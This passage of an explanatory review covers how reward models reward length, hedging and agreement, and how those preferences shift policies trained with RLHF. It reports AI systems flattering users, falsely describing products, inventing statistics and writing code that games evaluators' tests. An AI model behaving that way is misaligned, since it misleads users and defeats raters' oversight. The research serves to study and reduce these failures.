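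The direction of a length preference also depends on how it is measured. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores rise with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.37), although the same model penalised padding in the mathematics test. As Reber and colleagues warned, longer answers are often better in other ways, so the correlation alone would be misleading evidence of a length preference.

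### Removing a direction from the score

If one direction in the internal state carries an unwanted preference, removing that direction should remove the preference. Fein and colleagues built the directions from pairs. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's final internal states over hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. With the resulting direction p, the amount of hedging in an answer's state h is p · h. *Projection* then subtracts that amount along p:

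h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely, and a smaller value removes part of it. When the reward head is a single layer with weights w, the effect on the score r is easy to derive:

r′ = w · h′ + b = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

Projecting out a feature subtracts from each answer's score the amount of the feature in that answer multiplied by the head's weight on it. Suppose the head's weight on length is −0.5, a padded right answer has a length signal of 4 and a score of 3.0, and a concise wrong answer has a signal of 1 and a score of 3.8. The length penalty lowers the right answer's score by 2.0 and the wrong answer's by 0.5. After projection they score 5.0 and 4.3, so the right answer ranks higher.

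Projection removed most of the effect of length. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate of padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while that of concise correct answers stayed at about 81%. DeBERTa's inflated win rate on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, no better than its rate on concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The hedging penalty of 22.6 points shrank to roughly zero, with the five models ending between −3.6 and 1.8. Skywork-Llama-8B also began to score hedges differently depending on whether it had ranked the question correctly. On MMLU, it now preferred the direct version of the right answer on 65.4% of the questions it had ranked correctly, but on only 33.7% of those it had got wrong. The uniform penalty on hedging had been hiding this signal, which does track benefit.

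But projection can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and measured how well the highest-scoring version matched whether the model could answer the question. Full projection corrected a bias in Skywork-Qwen-8B, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it removed useful information and cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the direction left the correlation unchanged. An investigator therefore can't assume that a direction labelled "confidence" captures only tone.

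### Why projection fails for agreement

The researchers built an agreement direction from pairs in which the assistant either repeated the user's suggestion or gave another answer. Projecting out this direction barely reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions. On questions the model could answer by itself, the acceptance rate fell from 52% to 50%, averaged over the four question sets, and on mathematics it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model got wrong by itself, acceptance of the user's right answer fell from 82% to 28%. The results were a little better for Skywork-Qwen-8B, where projection reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 26% to 18% and acceptance of helpful ones from 44% to 26%.

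A reward model that ignores suggestions can't benefit from good ones, so the loss of help isn't surprising. It is more telling that AllenAI-Llama-8B still favored wrong answers when they were suggested. If agreement were a separate bonus along one direction, removing that direction would have removed the bonus and left the right answer ahead on nearly every question. Evidently the direction either missed much of what made the model favor suggested answers or also carried part of what separates right answers from wrong ones.

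Fein and colleagues favour the explanation that useful and harmful agreement share a direction. To check, they trained a simple classifier on the reward models' final internal states to distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The same kind of classifier detected length with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00 and hedging with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing a single direction cut the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509, so that direction held nearly all of the length signal.

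A reward model's activations can leave the training target ambiguous. At the layer that feeds the reward head, an investigator can find a direction for agreement and see that it raises the score, but can't tell from that direction whether the model is rewarding flattery or accuracy.

The final state contains some information about whether the user was right, since Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores come from that state and it sided with right users four times as often as with wrong ones. The classifier may have missed this information because it had to find one boundary that worked for thousands of different questions, whereas scores compare answers to a single prompt. A difference that is clear within each question could get lost in the variation between questions.

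### Evidence from inside language models

Work on ordinary language models suggests that layers before the final one may be more informative. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They varied whether the user's claim was true and extracted one direction for agreeing with true claims and another for agreeing with false ones. In layers 2 to 10 of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were almost identical (cosine 0.99). By layer 25 the cosine was 0.07, and the directions separated true from false agreement with an AUC above 0.97. After layer 30 they partly converged again.

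Adding the direction for false agreement in the later layers made the model repeat more false claims and hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. So the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, and the difference affected its behaviour. The pattern also held for Llama 3.1 8B, which several public reward models are built on.

A reward model might therefore represent the two kinds of agreement separately in its middle layers and merge them before the head. Repeating the classifier experiment on each layer of a reward model would test this. Even a clear separation wouldn't show that the score depends on the difference, because the head might use only what the two kinds have in common.

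*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found that a language model represents sycophantic and factual agreement in distinct regions. Steering with one direction sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of hard fact stayed above 70%. But the direction overlapped almost equally with both regions, so its geometry would not have predicted this selective effect. This is a reason for caution about any single "sycophancy direction".

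Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's stated opinion enters the internal state early and biases the model's search for an answer. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of attention heads suppresses the original answer. A direction built from stated opinions, like the one in the projection experiment, could miss this second mechanism.

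Scores on matched right and wrong cases are therefore better evidence of the training target than activations, which are more useful for explaining a pattern already found in the scores. Matching cases is harder when there is no answer key. For such cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that their grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a user who needed correcting.

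### Ratings before and after the outcome

Correctness is only a stand-in for benefit. A correct answer may be useless to the person who asked, and much of what people ask for, such as advice, has no reference answer to check against. A more direct approach is to ask people what they think of an answer when they read it, and again after they have acted on it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separated approval from benefit using a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products because only the chatbot could see their details. A customer's benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400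 scored 0.8.

They trained two versions of the chatbot on preference pairs that differed only in when the judge, a language model playing the customer, gave its opinion. For one version, the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, a language model first simulated what happened after the purchase, and the judge saw that outcome before choosing.

The rating is delayed because an immediate one would depend on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot's answer influences that expectation. A chatbot could then earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. The simulated outcome depends on the product the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it, so exaggeration no longer improves the rating. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

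Then 200 people used the two chatbots. They rated the service on a five-point scale right after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit by the formula | −0.16 | 0.43 |
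| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots equally when deciding what to buy. A reward model fitted to those ratings would have had almost no basis for scoring one above the other, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

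Higher immediate ratings went with higher benefit among people who used the chatbot trained on outcomes, but there was no significant relationship among those who used the other chatbot. Approval seems to be a reasonable guide to benefit while answers are honest, but not after training has taught a model to earn approval in other ways.

The setting favours this result, because the customer could learn only through the chatbot and the truth came out minutes later. No real money changed hands. People who bought nothing received no further information, so the second rating did not capture the harm of talking someone out of a good purchase. An investigator could still use the method by scoring conversations with a reward model and checking whether the scores follow the first rating or the second.

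### Raters who can't check

The shop customers could eventually see that the chatbot had misled them, but raters often never find out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters on tasks with known answers. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and paid more for correct verdicts. They compared answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena).

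Training with that reward model raised the share of answers people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

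The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. They invented plausible statistics and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained models sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained models' programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, answers improved and wrong answers misled people much less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

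In the programming task, two evaluators' verdicts on the same programs correlated at 0.63, but their verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. This gap means the evaluators shared some of their mistakes. A reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have learned those mistakes too.

These models are small by today's standards, and the exact rates are of historical interest. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size, because it requires only a rater with limited time and a policy that can produce convincing wrong answers. Better models produce more convincing wrong answers.

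### Affirming advice

Personal advice has no correct answer to check against, and people may approve of advice that doesn't benefit them even when nothing in it is false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be affirming or not.

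The people who received affirmation rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar questions. They also became 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply.

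Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people were indifferent to mild flattery in answers about subjects such as modern art. These experiments probably gave a different result because the replies concerned the participants' own conduct. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the preference for agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The experiments are consistent with that conjecture but don't test it, because no outsiders rated the same replies. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier source of preference data than the choices of hired raters.

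Participants may not have realised that they were rewarding agreement. According to Stanford University's account of the work (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire". Raters would find it hard to penalise wording like this, and a reward-model feature that detects phrases such as "you're right" would miss it.

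The experiments leave the size of the harm uncertain. They measured what people intended to do and did not check whether relationships suffered later. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap could come from disapproving replies pushing people toward an apology. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The evidence that affirmation did people a disservice is strongest in the two imagined disputes, where other people had already judged the conduct wrong.

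Data from real use suggest that users' approval falls after some kinds of harmful exchange but not others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, and flagged those in which the assistant could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users rated the flagged conversations more positively than average. Ratings were substantially below average when the assistant had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions, but still above average when it had actually distorted their beliefs about reality.

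The ratings covered whole conversations and can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, but the pattern fits the shop experiment. People who act on bad advice may see the consequences and think less of it, while people who believe something false have no reason to. Asking for ratings after the outcome therefore helps with harms that users eventually discover. For false beliefs, an investigator still needs a way to check the facts without relying on the user, as in the tests with right and wrong suggestions.

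## Predicting how a policy shifts under a given reward

A reward model that scores agreement above correction pushes the policy toward agreeing. The size of the shift depends on the scores, how often the policy agreed before training, and how strongly training optimises for the reward. For an idealised version of training, one formula predicts the shift from these three factors.

### Reweighting the base policy

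Training against a reward model balances high scores against staying close to the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its base probability, then average over the answers the new policy writes. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

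Here β is the strength of the optimization pressure. A larger β makes the penalty cheaper, so the policy can move further.

Write π₀(y) for the base probability of answer y, π(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its score. Moving a little probability onto y raises the average score in proportion to r(y). It also raises the penalty, in proportion to (1/β)(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the best policy, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can help, so the gain minus the cost must be the same for every answer:

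r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) under the base policy, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation.

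According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats it as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. It also notes that the algorithms developers run only approximate the objective behind this formula.

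### The same scores in different policies

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. One agrees with a mistaken user and scores 1.0, and the other corrects the user and scores 0.5. At strength 2, the agreeing answer's weight is e² ≈ 7.39 and the correction's is e¹ ≈ 2.72. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, multiplying each answer's probability by its weight gives 0.2 × 7.39 ≈ 1.48 for agreeing and 0.8 × 2.72 ≈ 2.17 for correcting, so the trained policy agrees 1.48 / 3.65 ≈ 40% of the time.

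If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.7%. In both cases training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.72, which is e raised to β times the score gap, but a policy that starts at odds of 1 to 99 still rarely agrees after training.

| Base policy agrees | After training at strength 2 | After training at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |
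| 50% | 73% | 99.3% |

The same reward model therefore produces different shifts in different policies. Someone who saw only the two policies trained at strength 2 might conclude that one developer had rewarded sycophancy and the other hadn't. The shift depends as much on the training strength, which outsiders rarely know, as on the starting point.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy can misrepresent its raters even if the reward model is perfect. At strength 1, the policy ends up split between two answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model splits the raters only if the base policy was equally likely to give either answer. When they drew pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is the cause, because a text's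 probability shrinks with every token. A behaviour such as agreeing can be expressed in many texts, so its total probability may be less extreme than that of any one text.

Training at strengths above 1 exaggerates the raters' majority. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer and the base policy is evenly split, training at strength 10 gives a policy that agrees 98% of the time. So a policy that nearly always does something is weak evidence that raters strongly preferred it.

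### When a behaviour grows

Real prompts have many possible answers, and both the agreeing and the correcting ones vary in score. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for this case. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is the average of g · e^(βr) minus the product of the averages of g and e^(βr), all under the base policy. By the reweighting formula, the new average of g is the base average of g · e^(βr) divided by Z. Since Z is the base average of e^(βr), subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. In the 20% example, the covariance is 1.48 − 0.2 × 3.65 = 0.75, and dividing by 3.65 gives the rise of 20 points.

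Since Z is always positive, a behaviour grows on a prompt exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential weight under the base policy. Over a set of prompts, it grows if the average of these changes is positive, even if it shrinks on many of them.

Reber and colleagues showed that a correlation between length and score is poor evidence that a reward model rewards length itself. But the correlation is the right quantity for predicting what the policy will do, because training raises the probability of whole answers, with all their features. If the answers with the best arguments also happen to be long, the policy's answers will get longer even if the reward model does not reward length itself.

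Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They built eight altered copies of a reward model, raising or lowering its reward for features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, scored the answers with the original and altered reward models, and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in score. They finalized these results as their forecasts before running any training.

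The analysis excludes two of the eight reward models because answers reached the length limit. For the other six, the forecast gave the same direction for all six starting policies in 20 of 24 cases, and in all 20 that direction was correct after 200 training steps. With one fitted constant per feature, the forecasts explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

As an alternative to the covariance, Wang and colleagues predicted the policy's shift from counterfactual edits, deleting a feature from an answer and recording how much the score fell. This explained only 50% of the change. Almost all of the shortfall was in length, where the edits explained 7% of the change and the covariance explained 84%. Counterfactual pairs are better for finding out what a reward model rewards, but predicting its effect on a policy also requires samples of that policy's answers.

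The fitted constants were only a fifth to a quarter of what the reweighting formula implies for the penalty used, so the formula predicted the direction of the change much better than its size. The same constants also worked in a harder test, where training switched to three different, unaltered reward models and the forecasts explained 66% of the change. Runs that depart further from the prediction are covered with the evidence on trained policies.

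### The average score gap

The exponential weight is awkward to work with because it depends on β. When pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the theorem simplifies. If the base policy agrees with probability p,

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

An investigator can estimate the last factor, the *average score gap*, by sampling and scoring answers of both kinds, without training anything. In the 20% example, the approximation and the exact formula both predict a rise of 0.8 points at strength 0.1. At strength 2, the approximation predicts 16 points and the exact formula predicts 20.

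The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy is equally likely to choose either option and close to zero when it almost always chooses the same one. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, will therefore shift very little. Better factual knowledge before this stage of training can protect a policy from a flawed reward model.

When training is strong, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the prediction from average scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections are curt and score 0 and the other 5% are tactful and score 3. Corrections then average 0.15, well below agreeing answers. Starting from a policy that agrees 20% of the time, training at strength 1 raises agreement to 26%. At strength 2, agreement falls to 8%, because a tactful correction now has a weight of e⁶ ≈ 403, compared with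 7.4 for an agreeing answer. Tactful corrections rise from 4% of answers in the base policy to 88%.

The reversal can also go the other way if a few of the agreeing answers score unusually high. When Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores for three randomly chosen prompts, the distributions were skewed to different degrees, so an investigator should look at the highest scores in each group as well as the averages. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve.

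The formula probably overstates the effect of the rarest answers, because a real policy can learn only from answers it writes. Wang and colleagues' policy wrote eight answers to each prompt at each step. An answer with a 4% chance would appear in about 28% of these groups of eight, but one with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear.

### How raters produce the gap

In the idealised case described earlier, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. This gap can come only from comparisons between the two kinds of answer.

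We can combine this with the reweighting formula to predict how raters' preferences change the policy. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing answer, the log-odds are 0.2. At strength 5, that multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, which raises a policy's rate of agreement from 20% to 40%. In this example, training amplifies a slight preference that the raters already had.

Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions doesn't remove this kind of bias. Raters with no view on a political question may still prefer whichever answer sides with the person asking. They would prefer supportive answers for people who support a government policy and critical answers for people who oppose it, so a reward model could learn to reward agreement even though the data favour neither side.

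One source of this lean may be people who rate answers to their own prompts, since they share the misconceptions in those prompts. Shapira and colleagues call these ratings *author-coupled* and conjecture that they make both reward models and policies more sycophantic than independent ratings would. LMArena collects its votes this way. A direct test would have prompt writers and independent raters label the same pairs, then compare the two groups' log-odds on pairs where one answer agrees with the prompt's misconception and the other corrects it. Until someone runs this test, the conjecture is only a reason to find out who the raters were.

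### Testing the prediction with best-of-N

Shapira and colleagues checked the link between the gap and behaviour using best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is simpler than training, and its effect has an exact formula. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely and a median answer becomes half as likely. A larger N favours the highest-scoring answers more strongly, much as a larger β does.

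Their experiment began with the gaps already described, which favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model with "Are you sure?" They split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement. Then they sampled answers from a different language model, without instructing it to agree or correct, and had the reward model pick the best of N.

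As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although a single pair of models isn't enough to establish that the reward model was responsible.

The best-of-N result is less surprising than it looks, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the sorting used answers from models that the researchers had told to agree or to correct, and the pattern might not have carried over to the policy's own answers. It did, so a gap measured on staged answers can predict the direction in which a policy's own answers will change.

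The 30 to 40% figure deserves more caution. Unlike the tests by Fein and colleagues, this test kept questions that the reward model couldn't answer by itself, so part of the gap may reflect missing knowledge. One prompt in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is not an error. The three reward models are also old, and Fein and colleagues found large differences among newer ones.

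An investigator can also apply the reweighting formula without training a policy, by sampling many answers from the base policy and weighting each by the exponential of its score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) did this with 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model grew, the gains in quality followed the same pattern as with best-of-N.

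### What the scores leave undetermined

The preference data leave a constant per prompt undetermined, but this constant doesn't affect the policy. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies every weight and Z by e^(βc), so the probabilities don't change. An investigator can therefore subtract the average score on each prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did, without losing anything that affects training.

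Rescaling the scores does change the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. In the two-answer example, the policy that went from 20% to 40% would go to 65%, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same. Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench depends only on the ranking, so two reward models with identical accuracy can produce noticeably different policies. Best-of-N also depends only on the ranking, so it can't reveal a difference in scale.

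Whether the preference data determine the scale depends on how the raters choose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares raters who always pick the better option with raters who follow a formula like Bradley-Terry, making more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Perfect raters show which option is better but not by how much. If all 100 choose the correction, the loss keeps falling as the gap in reward widens, so the final gap depends on when the developers stopped training. Inconsistent raters are more informative, because a 60–40 split implies a different gap from a 90–10 split.

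That result assumes unlimited data and raters who make mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes. If raters choose at random when they are tired, their choices will be closer to 50–50 and the fitted score gaps will shrink, even though their opinions of the answers haven't changed. The size of a score gap is therefore weaker evidence about raters' preferences than its sign.

Some training algorithms also discard part of the scores' scale. GRPO, a widely used one, divides each answer's advantage over the group by the spread of the group's scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the reward signal. The relative spacing of the scores for a prompt's answers still matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted their forecast for this and again predicted the direction of every stable change.

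### A penalty on agreement

If the formula predicts how much agreement will grow, it also gives the correction that would stop the growth. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the normally trained one, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with mistaken users no more often than the base policy did. They prove that there is only one, and that developers would get it by training on a corrected score:

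corrected score = r − λ, for answers that agree with a mistaken user

All other answers keep their scores. The penalty λ is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of the agreeing and the correcting answers. In the two-answer example, m₁/m₀ is e, so λ is 0.5, which equals the score gap, and the policy stays at 20%. In the example with rare tactful corrections, λ is 0.33 at strength 1 and zero at strength 2, because training at strength 2 already reduces agreement. Subtracting the average gap of 0.85 would have overcorrected at both strengths.

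The penalty stops training from making the policy more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the base policy or change the policy's preferences among agreeing answers. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with a mistaken user. This keeps agreement from rising on average, though it can still rise or fall on individual prompts.

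Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward model's score. A language model then gave feedback on 300 poems, sometimes after the user had said they liked or disliked the poem. Best-of-N sampling with the ordinary score, for N up to 32, made the feedback depend more on the user's stated opinion. With the corrected score, this dependence shrank as N grew.

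Best-of-N is a favourable setting for a probe because it only chooses among answers the base policy would have written anyway. The policy can't learn wording that the probe misses, as it could during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that optimising against it risks exploiting its errors. A detector can also miss implicit agreement, such as the reply that called two years of lying to a girlfriend "unconventional".

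The detector must also recognise when the user is wrong. Otherwise the penalty will destroy useful agreement, as happened when Fein and colleagues tried to remove an agreement direction. Where developers can already tell reliably that the user is mistaken, as with factual questions with an answer key, they could reward the correct answer directly. The penalty would be most valuable for personal advice and contested claims, where a reliable detector is also hardest to build.

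## Measuring what reaches the trained policy

A forecast based on the base policy's answers covers only the sampled prompts, but training can change answers to other prompts too. Training can also stop before the policy learns a preference. To find out what a policy learned, an investigator has to train it against a known reward model and then measure its answers.

The investigator first lists the features that a reward model seemed to favour in earlier tests. They then have the base policy answer held-out prompts and measure each feature in its answers. They measure length by word count, confidence by the policy's stated probability of being right, and sycophancy by the share of correct answers it drops when a user objects. After training the policy, they repeat the measurements on the same prompts. They need several training runs with different random seeds, because identical settings can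 produce different policies. Sorting the prompts by whether the reward model favours the feature on each one, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement, prevents opposite shifts from cancelling in the average.

Best-of-N is a cheaper substitute for training, but it can't show what the policy would learn to write.

### Length, the feature with the longest record

Researchers have studied how a preference for length passes from reward models to policies for more years than they have studied any other feature. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, reviews this work. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that training against reward models directly caused policies to write longer answers. They also tried to prevent this by balancing the preference data so that long answers no longer won more often than short ones.

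On the WebGPT dataset, balancing cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model seems to have relied mostly on length before balancing. On another dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and a simulated rater preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one just 44% of the time.

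These results are history, but they were an early sign that removing one preference can damage something else.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues ran a newer version of this experiment and measured more features. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using GRPO for 600 steps on general prompts. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

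reward = score − λ × (tokens in the answer / 100)

Four policies were trained at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter earns 2.7 more points. The policies were then tested on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On TriviaQA they answered in their own words and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

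| | Base policy | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been in the base policy. This is a little surprising, because Fein and colleagues had found that a Skywork model of this size strongly favours confident wording. The 600 training steps may have been too few for the preference to take hold, or the training prompts may rarely have given the policy a reason to express doubt. The preference may also affect phrases like "I'm not sure" without affecting the percentages the policy states.

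The same caution applies to stranger preferences. A separate audit of this reward model found that it rewards 10 of the 17 attributes tested even though a language-model judge disfavors them. They include triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The auditors warn that a policy trained against the model might not learn any of these preferences, so the findings describe only the reward model until someone observes the same preferences in a trained policy.

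With the penalty, answers got shorter as intended, and MMLU accuracy didn't fall. But checking only length and MMLU would have missed the penalty's harms. At λ = 8, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, so the gap between them grew from 24 points to 43. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty moved the optimization pressure from length to confidence. Hedges add tokens, and the reward model already scored them lower, so a policy that leaves them out gets both a smaller penalty and a higher score. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence for the penalised policies' answers. The rise in confidence is also small, and the 95% intervals at λ = 0 and λ = 8 just touch (0.78–0.82 and 0.82–0.85). The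 loss of accuracy is much larger, though it varied a lot between seeds (interval 0.29–0.52). The penalty may simply have made the policy worse at open-ended questions.

Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the idea that penalising one flaw shifts optimisation pressure to others. They applied the same kind of penalty to three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals, which the penalty didn't address. This evidence is qualitative, and they didn't compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

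### One reward model, two base policies

How much of a reward model's preference reaches the trained policy also depends on the policy. Liu and colleagues edited the reward head of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model with their BiasReducer method, and trained two policies against the model before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for unnecessary verbosity, sycophancy and quality.

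| Policy | Trained against | Words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing (base policy) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nothing (base policy) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward model | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

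The original reward model lengthened Qwen's answers by 21% and Llama's by 6%. Sycophancy nearly doubled in Llama and rose only slightly in Qwen, though the rates are low enough that a few answers could account for this. An investigator who had trained only Qwen would have said the reward model teaches verbosity, but with only Llama they might have worried more about flattery.

Changing only how the reward head weighted certain features removed most of the extra length in both policies. This ties the lengthening to the reward model's preferences for those features much more firmly than a comparison with the base policy could. However, the experiment didn't measure stated confidence or factual accuracy, so it couldn't have caught a loss like the one on TriviaQA.

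### Planting a preference and looking for it

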